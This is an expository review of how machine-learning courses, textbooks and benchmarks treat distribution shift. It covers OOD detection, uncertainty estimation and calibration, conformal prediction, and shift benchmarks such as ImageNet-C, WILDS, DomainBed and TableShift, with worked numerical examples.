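The main cause is that the detector can learn which known classes an OOD dataset resembles. If the OOD images it learns from are all of wild flowers, it may treat closeness to the class "daisy" as a sign that an image is OOD, which doesn't help with photographs of fabric. To test this, Lee and Kang gave a detector each image's distances to all the classes. When the distances were in class order, the usual test overstated the AUROC on ImageNet by 8.3 points. Sorting the distances by size, so that the detector could not tell which class each belonged to, reduced the overstatement to 3.1 points.

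For linear rules, they derive a formula for the loss of separation between familiar and OOD scores on a new dataset:

loss = ‖Δ‖ (1 − cos θ)

Δ is the displacement from the average familiar input to the average input in the new dataset, and θ is the angle between Δ and the average displacement of the practice datasets. If every OOD dataset lay in the same direction, the detector would lose none of the possible separation. The cosine of θ averaged 0.91 for measures that hide class identity, a loss of about 9%, and 0.42 for those that reveal it, a loss of about 58%.

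These results don't undermine the scores for softmax confidence or energy, which developers can use without fitting anything to OOD data. They also support OpenOOD's practice of choosing a single setting on a separate validation dataset. A developer who fits anything more elaborate should hold out at least one whole OOD dataset for the final test.

### Which warnings reach students?

Yang and colleagues repeat several of these warnings. They note that some OOD test sets contain known classes, that methods developed on small images may fail on ImageNet, and that the success of outlier exposure depends on how closely the outliers used in training resemble those the detector meets later. They also mention that density models can assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones.

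Their survey was published in 2021 and revised in July 2022, so it predates the learnability results and the later criticisms. It describes theory as largely underexplored. Its section on evaluating OOD detectors defines AUROC and FPR95 but doesn't discuss how rare OOD inputs are, so a student could finish it without realising that most of a high-scoring detector's alarms may be false.

Tamang and colleagues compare methods by the best results in the original papers, without rerunning them, so a method can look better only because of its network, dataset or tuning. OpenOOD was designed to solve this problem. Students can learn the vocabulary from Yang and colleagues, but the benchmark papers are the place to look for evidence about which detectors work. Lee and Kang is worth reading before trusting any score fitted to OOD data.

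## Do models know when they are unsure under shift?

OOD detectors mostly look for unknown classes, but a blurred photograph of a familiar object can also mislead a classifier. If the classifier's confidence falls when it is more likely to be wrong, a person can check the low-confidence cases. *Practical Uncertainty Estimation & Out-of-Distribution Robustness in Deep Learning*, a 2020 NeurIPS tutorial by Dustin Tran, Jasper Snoek and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, is a good introduction. Tran and colleagues are concerned about the harm from confident mistakes, for instance in health care or self-driving cars.

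### Noise and ignorance

The tutorial separates two sources of uncertainty. Data (aleatoric) uncertainty comes from noise, imprecise measurements and missing information. In the patient example, age alone can't determine who is ill, however many patients the developer studies. Model (epistemic) uncertainty arises because many models fit the same training data. If those data contain no children, two models that make the same predictions for every adult may make different ones for a child. More examples can reduce model uncertainty but not data uncertainty, although Tran and colleagues add that a new measurement, such as a blood test, can reduce data uncertainty.

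The usual way to measure the two takes several plausible models and splits the entropy of their average prediction:

entropy of the average = average entropy of each model + disagreement between models

The first term on the right stands for noise and the second for ignorance. Here are three pairs of models whose average risk estimate is always 50%:

| The two estimates | Total | Noise | Ignorance |
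|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 10% and 90% | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 0% and 100% | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |

Researchers disagree about whether this formula measures the right things. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a blog post for the machine-learning conference ICLR, discusses a case like the last row, where the models disagree as much as possible and the formula therefore gives maximum ignorance. Other researchers define ignorance by how many models remain plausible. By that definition it is close to zero, because training has ruled out all but two.

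*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for more than two quantities. It shows that the formula only estimates how much uncertainty more data would remove, and that the estimate can be poor. For example, if every model answers 50% for an unfamiliar input, the formula attributes all the uncertainty to noise, even if a few more examples would remove it. The paper instead starts from a decision and defines uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action, calculated from the model's own predictions. The argument continued in 2026 with *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, which offers another way to divide up the risk, and *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, whose title rejects the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty.

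Experiments also count against the formula. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, applied it to twelve methods on ImageNet. For every method, the estimates of noise and ignorance had a rank correlation of at least 0.78, while the data could explain a correlation of at most about 0.45. Combining two unrelated measures worked better, as Mahalanobis distance and an ordinary classifier's uncertainty had a correlation of only 0.15. The formula therefore doesn't separate noise from ignorance, though other measures may.

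### Calibration error

A model is calibrated if its predictions are right as often as its confidence implies. The expected calibration error sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (share of predictions in bin) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

The patient model calls everybody healthy, with 60% confidence for old patients and 90% for young ones. Its calibration error depends on where it is used:

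| Population | Share old | Accuracy, old (confidence 60%) | Accuracy, young (confidence 90%) | Overall accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 50% | 60% | 90% | 75% | 0 |
| Retirement town | 80% | 60% | 90% | 66% | 0 |
| Research hospital | 60% | 33% | 75% | 50% | 0.22 |
| Vaccinated town | 50% | 80% | 90% | 85% | 0.10 |

At the hospital, for example, the error is 0.6 × 0.27 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.22. The model responds ideally to the shift in the retirement town, where its accuracy and average confidence both drop by nine points.

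A model can have a low calibration error without being useful. Giving every training patient a 25% risk would also produce an error of zero, but it wouldn't help identify who is more likely to be ill. Tran and colleagues therefore also teach the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower scores are better, and the more informative model, which uses age, scores 0.165, compared with 0.188 for the constant prediction.

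### Four ways to improve confidence

**Temperature scaling** divides the logits by a temperature T, as ODIN does, but the developer chooses the T that gives the lowest loss on held-out data. With logits of 4, 1 and 0, setting T to 2 lowers the confidence from 94% to 74%. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, used temperature scaling because the networks of the time were overconfident. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can reduce the loss further only by raising the network's confidence. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling cut one network's calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%. But Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out data used to set the temperature have the same distribution as the new data, and a temperature that suits clear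 photographs may not suit blurred ones.

**Bayesian approximations** average over many possible settings of the network's weights, θ, instead of relying on one:

p(y|x, data) = ∫ p(y|x, θ) p(θ|data) dθ ≈ (1/K) Σ p(y|x, θₖ)

The posterior p(θ|data) gives the plausibility of each setting, but it is far too complicated to compute for a large network. Variational inference replaces it with a simpler distribution q, often a separate normal distribution for each weight, and chooses q to minimise

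−E_q[log p(data|θ)] + KL(q ‖ prior)

The first term rewards fitting the data, and the second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises moving away from the prior, the distribution assumed before training. The Laplace approximation is simpler because it fits a normal distribution around the weights of a trained network. Tran and colleagues point out that both methods describe only the neighbourhood of one solution, although very different networks may fit the data equally well.

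**Monte Carlo dropout** leaves dropout on during use, runs each input through the network many times and averages the predictions. This needs no extra training, but every prediction takes longer.

**Deep ensembles** average the predictions of several copies of a network, each trained from a different random starting point. If one copy gives a strange image a 98% probability of being a cat and another gives it a 98% probability of being a dog, the average is split about evenly between the two. Averaging doesn't help when all the copies make the same mistake with high confidence.

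Five networks take about five times as much computation to train and run as one. BatchEnsemble uses fewer resources by sharing one large weight matrix among the members and giving each member two short vectors that rescale the matrix's rows and columns. For a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, each member needs 2,000 numbers of its own instead of a million.

### What happens as the shift grows

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared these methods under shift. They used images, newsgroup posts, records of clicks on advertisements and bacterial DNA. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they applied 16 kinds of damage, such as blur, at five levels of strength. These are the calibration errors across the damaged versions:

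| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, 75th percentile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Variational inference | 0.064 | 0.187 | not tested | not tested |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

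Accuracy and calibration got worse for every method as damage to the test images increased. Good calibration on ordinary images usually didn't carry over to damaged ones. Ensembles performed best overall, and five networks gave most of the benefit of ten. Making a single network wider didn't have the same effect, so the benefit doesn't come from size alone. Dropout improved calibration on ImageNet, but its median Brier score was slightly worse than an ordinary network's (0.754 against 0.733). The ensemble had the best score of the three, at 0.667.

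The ranking differed on some data. For the advertisements, temperature scaling raised the median calibration error from 0.097 to 0.113, and the ensemble, at 0.100, was no better calibrated than an ordinary network. On handwritten digits, variational inference had the lowest accuracy on normal images but performed best under strong shifts. On the DNA test, which mixed known and unknown bacteria, even the best method was right less than 65% of the time when its confidence was 90% or more.

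### What later models changed

Some newer networks keep their calibration better than the ones in that study. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues tested 180 image classifiers in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021). Calibration declined more slowly under shift in vision transformers and MLP-Mixers, which don't use the convolutions of older image networks. Larger models were also better calibrated under shift, though slightly worse on ordinary images.

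Minderer and colleagues suspect that a network's design affects calibration more than the amount of training data does. Expanding the data for pretraining, the first stage of training, from 1.3 million to 300 million images made models more accurate, but one model's calibration error on ordinary images stayed at 0.0185. For the best designs, the researchers consider the loss of accuracy under shift a bigger practical problem than the loss of calibration.

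Mucsányi and colleagues tested older networks, pretrained and then adapted with 18 different methods. Under the strongest image damage, accuracy on ImageNet fell below 25%, but for nearly every method, confidence separated right predictions from wrong ones almost as well as it did on undamaged images. On CIFAR-10, confidence became worse at separating them as accuracy fell. They conclude that uncertainty estimates on ImageNet are robust to shift. Their evidence supports this for ranking predictions, but they report calibration only for the mildest damage, so they don't show that the probabilities stay accurate under a strong shift.

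### Prediction sets with a guarantee

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It works with any classifier:

1. Hold back n labelled examples. Score each one as 1 minus the probability that the classifier gives to the true label.
2. Find q, the score in position 0.9(n + 1), rounded up, when the scores are in ascending order. With 99 examples, this is the 90th.
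3. For a new input, return every label whose score is at most q.

If the new case comes from the same distribution as the 99 examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are sorted, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds even for a bad classifier, which produces larger sets.

The coverage guarantee is an average over all cases, so it may not hold when the mix of cases changes. Suppose the prediction sets contain the true label for 98% of young patients and 82% of old ones. Coverage is 90% when half the patients are old, but falls to about 85% in a retirement town where 80% are old.

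In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019), Tibshirani and co-authors restore the guarantee by giving each held-back score an importance weight, which in the town is again 1.6 for old patients and 0.4 for young ones. The total also includes the new input's weight, as if its score were infinitely high. The cut-off q is the lowest score at which the weights of all scores up to that point reach at least 90% of the total.

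If the new input's weight is more than 10% of the total, no finite cut-off is high enough, so the set contains every label, which satisfies the guarantee but is useless. With 99 examples whose weights average 1, this happens for any new input with a weight above 11.

The method needs the same conditions as reweighting, and the developer must also know the weights. *KMM-CP* (2026) estimates them by kernel mean matching, so coverage depends on the quality of the estimates. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) covers extensions to label shift and work on shifts of limited size.

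### Language models

The 2020 tutorial is mostly about classifiers. Shelmanov, Panov and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, teach methods for models that write text. They focus on the harm from hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact, and worry that these will undermine users' trust. The Association for Computational Linguistics reports that more than 300 people attended the first session, in Vienna.

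Many uncertainty methods for classifiers don't transfer well to language models, because a language model produces a long series of words, each depending on the earlier ones. The probability of a sentence can also be misleading. If a model divides its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris", each answer looks uncertain even though both mean the same thing. One remedy, semantic entropy, groups answers by meaning before measuring uncertainty.

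The programme that Shelmanov, Panov and colleagues (2026) taught in Singapore covers several ways to estimate a language model's uncertainty. Some use the probabilities the model assigns to words, and others generate several answers and compare them, ask the model to state its confidence, or train a small classifier on its internal activations. Comparing answers fails when the model makes the same mistake every time. *Uncovering Confident Failures* addresses this by also measuring disagreement among several language models, much as a deep ensemble would.

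The field is growing quickly. The tutorial's software contained more than a dozen methods in 2025, and Panov and colleagues (2026) put the number at more than forty. But shift has become a smaller part of the subject. Tran and colleagues devote much of their tutorial to it, while the abstract of ECIR's 2026 edition mentions OOD detection only as one of several uses. The older tutorial is still the better starting point for students who want to learn about shift.

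### Abstain, defer or fall back

For medical images, Tran and colleagues give the simple rule of trusting the model when its confidence is above a threshold and deferring to a human otherwise. Guo and colleagues say that a car should rely more on its other sensors when its camera system has low confidence. For text, Shelmanov and colleagues teach selective generation, in which the system withholds doubtful answers, but *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) reports that researchers haven't agreed on how to turn a language model's probabilities into a score for deciding when to abstain.

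The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. In one of the tutorial's examples, missing a disease has a loss of 10 and a false alarm has a loss of 1. If a doctor's review has a loss of 0.5 and is always right, the policy with the lowest expected loss is to call patients healthy below a risk of 5%, call them ill above 50% and refer everyone in between. This requires accurate probabilities. If the model estimates a 3% risk for patients whose true risk is 8%, it will call them healthy, with an expected loss of 0.8 per patient instead of the 0.5 from referring them.

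Dietterich's *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning* (2024) describes the aim of abstaining as guaranteeing high accuracy on the remaining predictions. A confidence threshold chosen before a shift can't guarantee this afterwards, even if confidence still separates right predictions from wrong ones equally well. Suppose a threshold accepts 90% of right predictions and 30% of wrong ones. If the classifier is right 80% of the time, about 92% of the accepted predictions are right. If a shift cuts its accuracy to 25% and the acceptance rates stay the same, only half of the accepted predictions are right.

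Deferring also requires people with time to review the cases. If a shift lowers the model's confidence across a whole hospital, doctors will get many more cases at once. The tutorial's flowchart ends at "Defer to Human", so a hospital that uses it needs its own plan for the cases that nobody has time to review.

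## What do students learn from benchmark suites?

The most reliable way to measure how much accuracy a model loses under a shift is to test it on shifted data. A benchmark suite provides that data, along with training data and a scoring rule, so students can run a method and compare their results with published ones. That makes suites easy to assign. Hashimoto has every student test a method on a shift task. Gokhale, in *CMSC 491/691*, a course on robust machine learning at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, assigns the papers on OpenOOD and DomainBed, a suite for domain generalization.

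### Damaged photographs and new ones

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by corrupting ImageNet's validation images in 15 ways. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather (such as snow and fog) and digital effects (such as JPEG compression). Each has five levels of severity, which gives 75 versions of the validation set. The object in each picture stays the same, so this is covariate shift. They measure harm as lost accuracy, though they also have safety-critical uses in mind.

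Fog hides more than a change in brightness does, so they divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. For corruption c, with E the error rate at severity s,

CE_c = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c)

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of this figure over all 15 corruption types. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and ResNet-50, a later network, scored 76.7%.

Most of that improvement comes from ResNet-50 being better on clean images. Suppose some damage to the images raises AlexNet's error from 43.5% to 80%. ResNet-50's error would be 76.7% of that, or about 61%, up from 23.9% on clean images. Both networks' error rises by about 37 points. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also report a relative score that subtracts the clean error, and by that measure they found almost no progress from AlexNet to ResNet.

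Accuracy can fall even when images aren't corrupted by effects such as snow or blur. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019) tried to make a second ImageNet test set with as little shift as possible. They collected photographs from the same website, uploaded at around the same time, and gave paid workers the original labelling instructions. On the resulting 10,000 images, called ImageNet-V2, accuracy was roughly 11 to 14 percentage points lower than on the original test set.

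AlexNet's accuracy fell from 56.5% on the old test set to 44.0% on the new one, and the best model's fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Chance can't explain drops this large, because with 10,000 images it moves a score by only about one point. Years of tuning on the old test set doesn't seem to explain them either, because recent models would then have gained little on the new set, and each extra point on the old set came with about 1.1 points on the new. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images are slightly harder. They could recover almost the original scores by keeping only the easiest candidates, so small decisions about which photographs to keep can change scores as much as years of research.

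### Real shifts and fair comparisons

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, collected shifts of the kind that models meet in use. Three of the datasets give an idea of the range:

- Camelyon17: the model looks for tumours in tissue slides, and the test slides come from a hospital absent from training, with different staining and imaging.
- iWildCam: the model names animals photographed by automatic cameras, and the test cameras are in new places.
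- FMoW: the model classifies satellite images, with training images from 2002 to 2013 and test images from 2016 to 2018. Its score is its accuracy in the region where it does worst.

Even the best models of the time lost significant accuracy under such shifts. Camelyon17 is the most alarming of the three. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori et al., 2021) reports that networks with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance level) to 95% at the new one.

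In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) suspected that unequal testing conditions had made some domain generalization methods look better than they were. Their suite, DomainBed, has seven datasets, each divided into domains. In one of them, PACS, a model might be trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons and then tested on sketches. They compared nine methods under the same conditions and found that carefully tuned ordinary training matched the best of the others.

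Tuning is difficult here because the developer has no data from the new domain. Suppose a method classifies 80% of sketches correctly with its best setting, but 70% with the setting that works best on the training domains. A researcher who uses the sketches to choose the setting will report 80%, but a user who has only the training domains to choose with will get 70%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz regard a method as incomplete unless it comes with a rule for choosing its settings.

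### Accuracy on the line

The orderly pattern in ImageNet-V2 turned out to be common. Miller and colleagues measured the accuracy of more than 3,000 models before and after various shifts. They rescaled each accuracy with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, which spreads out scores near 100%, and plotted the two accuracies against each other. A straight line explained 99.6% of the variation for ImageNet-V2 and 98.4% for FMoW. Old methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same lines as neural networks. Models trained for longer or on more data of the same kind stayed on the same line, though their position on it changed.

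The theory of domain adaptation only limits how far apart the two accuracies can be, so it doesn't predict a line. Miller and colleagues offer a simple model that does. Two classes are normally distributed around μ and −μ with standard deviation σ. The shift multiplies μ by α and σ by γ, and also moves the mean a distance β in a random direction Δ. For a linear classifier with weights θ,

Φ⁻¹(accuracy after) = (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(accuracy before) + (β/γσ) (θ·Δ)/‖θ‖

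In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to θ, so the last term nearly vanishes and every linear classifier lies close to the same line. If α = 0.7 and γ = 1, 90% accuracy falls to about 82%, and 98% falls to about 92%.

The argument fails if the shift changes the shape of the data. When Miller and colleagues added ordinary random noise to small photographs, the line explained only 44% of the variation. When the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the photographs, it explained 93%. Camelyon17 had no clear line. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy labels combined with irrelevant features can reverse the relation, so that models with better ordinary accuracy do worse after the shift.

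*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that when the line holds for accuracy, the share of inputs on which two networks agree follows almost the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so a developer can fit the line to agreement and use it to predict accuracy on new data. But *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) finds that when a misleading feature correlates with the label, the points bend into a moon shape and agreement lies above accuracy, so the prediction would be too optimistic.

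### Shifts in tables

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) assembles 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from sources such as surveys and hospital records. A model that predicts whether a pupil will answer the next question correctly loses 34 points of accuracy at new schools, while one that predicts income loses about 1 point in new regions. None of the 19 methods tested consistently beat ordinary models that combine many decision trees. Methods built for shift, including IRM and domain-adversarial training, tended to narrow the gap between familiar and new data by doing worse on familiar data. Gardner and colleagues included only tasks where the accuracy of good baseline models changed significantly under shift, so TableShift can't show how often shift is harmful.

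They found bigger losses where the share of positive labels had changed more, and no clear relation with changes in p(y|x). In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) seem to find the opposite with their own suite, WhyShift. They examined 169 pairs of populations where accuracy fell by more than 8 points from one to the other, and in 87% of the pairs, changes in p(y|x) accounted for over half of the loss. Their explanation is that a photograph usually contains everything a person needs to label it, whereas a census record omits much of what determines someone's income.

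To divide up the loss, they use a method from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023). It constructs a shared population S from inputs that are common in both the old and the new one. With R(x) the error rate at input x,

total change = [E_S(R_old) − E_old(R_old)] + E_S(R_new − R_old) + [E_new(R_new) − E_S(R_new)]

The middle term compares the two relations on the same inputs, so it measures the change in p(y|x). The outer terms measure the change in p(x). For the research hospital in the patient example, where the error from predicting that nobody is ill rises by 25 points, the middle term is about 21 points. Yet the hospital is a pure case of label shift, so the two suites may disagree partly because they use terms differently.

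The best lesson in WhyShift is that adding a missing input can recover much of the accuracy a model loses in a new place. A model trained to predict income in California was 81.7% accurate there and 71.4% accurate in Puerto Rico. When Liu and colleagues added how well a person speaks English as an input, accuracy in Puerto Rico rose to 79.7%. The relation between income and the original inputs differed between the two places mostly because this input was missing.

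Changes in p(y|x) also tend to break the line. The last column shows how much of the variation in accuracy after the shift a straight line explains, across 22 methods with many settings each:

| Shift | Accuracy lost | Share due to p(y\|x) | Explained by a line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 points | 0% | 84% |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 points | 13% | 75% |
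| Income, California to South Dakota | 9.9 points | 65% | 50% |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% | 19% |
| Taxi journeys, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% | 51% |
| Road accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 points | 60% | 4% |

The pattern is loose, as the taxis show, but the two shifts with the smallest changes in p(y|x) have the best fits.

Recent evidence for the line is mixed. In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine large pretrained models on three TableShift tasks. Models that did better before the shift usually did better after it, and AUROC fell by between 0.003 and 0.060. The smaller drops mean little on the loan task, because its unshifted test set has only 278 people and chance alone can easily move AUROC by 0.03. For language models, *Do Generalisation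 Results Generalise?* (2025) tests whether doing well on one shifted test predicts doing well on another, and finds no clear trend after removing the effect of performance on unshifted data. A good score on a single shifted test is therefore weak evidence of general robustness.

### Out of distribution for which model?

A test set is out-of-distribution only relative to some training data. When ImageNet was the standard training set, a set of sketches was clearly out-of-distribution, because ImageNet consists almost entirely of photographs. Models trained on web data have already seen sketches and blurred photographs.

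Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, measured how much this matters for CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. Earlier work had removed near-copies of the test images from CLIP's training data and found that it still did well. But about 11 million drawings and other renditions remained. Mayilvahanan and colleagues hand-labelled 19,000 images, trained classifiers to tell photographs from renditions, and extracted 57 million images that were almost certainly photographs. They then trained CLIP from scratch on equally large datasets:

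| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random images from the web | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP loses more than half of its accuracy on renditions when its training data contains none. The loss was similar for training sets of 4 to 57 million images, so it is plausible, though not certain, that much larger models behave the same way. Mayilvahanan and colleagues say web-scale training creates only an illusion of generalization. That is a fair criticism of the tests, but including sketches in the training data is still a good solution for someone who needs a model to recognise sketches. It gives no assurance that the model will recognise images in a style that the web lacks.

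Researchers have tried several ways to fix the benchmarks. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) proposes new rules and leaderboards meant to limit leaks from pretraining, and *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) calls for harder tests. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) splits DomainBed's images by whether the pretrained model already matches them with the right label. Specialised methods do very well on the correctly matched images, partly because the split puts the images that were already easy for the model in that group.

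*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) instead introduced six kinds of damage that rarely occur online, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures. Scores on ImageNet-C had levelled off among strong models, so it no longer separated them well. On LAION-C, the scores of nine web-trained models had a standard deviation of about 27 points, compared with about 10 on older tests. The task is hard but possible, since training one model on the same kinds of damage raised its accuracy on images covered in stickers from 25% to 67%. The best models also matched or beat the best of 19 human volunteers on most of the distortions.

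The newest models in that comparison, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are several generations old, so it doesn't show whether LAION-C still separates the strongest ones. Results on strange mosaics are also little help in predicting how a model will handle images from a hospital's new scanner. Some of the older real-world tests remain in use for this reason. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which covers detecting harmful shift in pretrained models for tabular data, includes Camelyon17 and PACS among its 14 datasets. The losses across those datasets range from negligible to catastrophic.

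### What a score can teach

A student who runs a good classifier on ImageNet-V2 will see it misclassify ordinary-looking photographs, which is more memorable than a definition of dataset shift. Shared tests also make it harder to exaggerate a method's benefits, as DomainBed showed.

Students risk coming to think of robustness as one number. The mean corruption error (mCE) gives frost the same weight as JPEG compression, although frost is irrelevant to medical scans. An average can also hide a group for which the model fails, so FMoW's worst-region score is a better example for coursework. Accuracy can rise even as the risk estimates get worse, as in the example of the vaccinated town.

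What students learn also depends on the assigned reading. Hashimoto assigns Miller and colleagues' paper, and a student who read only its main result might decide that raising ordinary accuracy is enough. Gokhale assigns a 2023 paper by Damien Teney and co-authors on real datasets where ordinary accuracy and accuracy on shifted data are sometimes inversely related. *B9145*, a Columbia course on trustworthy AI, assigns both DomainBed and the method for dividing up a loss, so its students learn to ask what changed as well as how much accuracy fell. A good exercise would be to train the same network on Camelyon17 from ten random starting points. The scores at familiar hospitals would probably be close together, and students would have to explain why the scores at the new hospital varied more.

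## How much about shift do general textbooks and university courses include?

The longest account of shift in the general textbooks is chapter 19 of Murphy's *Probabilistic Machine Learning: Advanced Topics*, "Beyond the iid assumption". It fills pages 727 to 762, about 3% of the book. Murphy covers the types of shift and their causes, tests for detecting them, OOD detection, importance weighting, domain adaptation, label shift, invariant risk minimization and learning from changing data streams. Earlier chapters cover calibration, conformal prediction and deep ensembles.

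The chapter covers so many topics in its 36 pages that each method gets little space. Importance weighting and label shift get about a page each, and distributionally robust optimization gets less. Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model, get about seven pages. The chapter is a good overview, but a student who wants to correct a real shift will need a fuller source.

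### A shorter section for beginners

*Dive into Deep Learning* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2021) gives shift 13 pages, but places them early. In the 2023 version, the section comes before the chapter on multilayer networks, so even a student who stops halfway through the book will probably have read about shift. The section describes harms ranging from wasted money to worse medical care for groups that developers overlooked.

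*Environment and Distribution Shift*, the book's section on the topic, also teaches a practical way to correct covariate shift. Students train a classifier to separate old inputs from new ones, then weight each old example by min(exp(h(x)), c), where h(x) is the classifier's score and the cap c stops a few examples from dominating. In the exercises, they program both a detector and a corrector. However, the correction wouldn't help with the section's first example of covariate shift, in which a model is trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then given cartoons. The two sets of images barely overlap, so no photograph should get a large weight.

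Lipton and Smola, two of the book's four authors, helped develop the confusion-matrix method for label shift that the section teaches. Students should check the definition of the matrix C before they program it. The section defines each entry as a share of all validation predictions, then solves C p = μ for the new class shares p. With that definition, the solution is the class weights instead of the shares. At the research hospital from the earlier example, it would be 2 for ill patients and 2/3 for healthy ones, and a share can't be 2. A student who followed the instructions and divided by the training shares would get weights of 8 and 0.89, and the model would train as if 75% of patients were ill, when the true figure is 50%.

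The remedy is to divide each column of C by its total, so that the entries are rates within each true class:

0.8 p_ill + 0.4 p_healthy = 0.6
0.2 p_ill + 0.6 p_healthy = 0.4

This gives 0.5 for each class, which is correct.

The blood-test startup example may also confuse a careful student. *Environment and Distribution Shift* calls it extreme covariate shift, and a reader on the section's forum asks whether it is really label shift. Neither name fits well. The ill samples came from older men and the healthy ones from students, so in training, anyone with an older man's hormone levels was ill. Many real patients with those levels are healthy, so p(y|x) changes. Healthy people's blood samples also differ between training and use, so p(x|y) changes too. Covariate shift would be the right name only if a blood sample determined who was ill. Even then, weighting the training data couldn't make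 up for its lack of healthy older men.

In other examples, models learn the wrong cue. One company trained a roadside detector for self-driving cars partly on images from a video-game engine. The detector worked well on other images from the engine but failed badly in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with the same simple texture and the detector had learned to recognise that texture. The section also includes a story, probably an urban legend, about an army classifier that seemed to find tanks in a forest but had learned to recognise shadows.

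### Models that change their surroundings

*Environment and Distribution Shift* goes further than most introductions in discussing models that alter the data they later learn from. In its example of predictive policing, a department sends more patrols where a model forecasts more crime. The patrols find more crime there, and the records of it are used to train the next model.

Whether the imbalance grows depends on how the department uses the forecast. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but by chance one has 60% of the recorded crimes. If patrols are proportional to recorded crime, and discoveries are proportional to patrols, the split stays at 60 to 40, so the error persists but doesn't grow. If patrols are instead proportional to the square of recorded crime, which favours the worse-looking district more strongly, that district's share rises to 69% and then 84%.

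A seminar at the Technion gives this problem more room, with "decision-dependent distribution shift", "strategic classification" and "performative prediction" among its 12 topics. In performative prediction, the distribution D(θ) depends on the parameters θ of the model in use, so the developer wants to minimise

E over z from D(θ) of L(z; θ)

Changing the model changes the data as well as the predictions. In the earlier example of preventive treatment, doctors treat a patient if the predicted risk is above 0.30, which lowers the actual risk to 0.20. Otherwise the actual risk is 0.40. No prediction matches the risk that follows it, so repeated retraining never settles on one value. Predicting just over 0.30 gives the lowest average squared error. This overstates the risk but keeps the patients in treatment.

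### Hardt and Recht on what a test score means

*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) has no chapter on shift, but the subject comes up in the chapter on datasets, where Hardt and Recht discuss ImageNet-V2 and a similar new test set for CIFAR-10. They conclude from the drop in accuracy on both that generalization in the usual sense is "interpolation", meaning doing well on more data from the same source. They see no good reason to expect a model to do well on data from elsewhere. They also worry about social harms, such as extra burdens on people who are already disadvantaged.

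They give more space to a rival explanation for the drop, that researchers had tuned their models to the old test set. In theory, such tuning could greatly inflate scores. Someone could generate k random classifiers, keep those that happen to beat chance on the test set, and combine them by majority vote. The combined classifier would score well above 50% on that test set but do no better than chance on new data. For n test examples, the gap between the two scores can be of order √(k/n), compared with √((log k)/n) when nobody uses earlier scores to choose later models. Leaving out constants, 1,000 models and 10,000 examples give 0.32 in the first case and 0.03 in the second. But the ImageNet-V2 results suggested that heavy tuning doesn't explain the drop.

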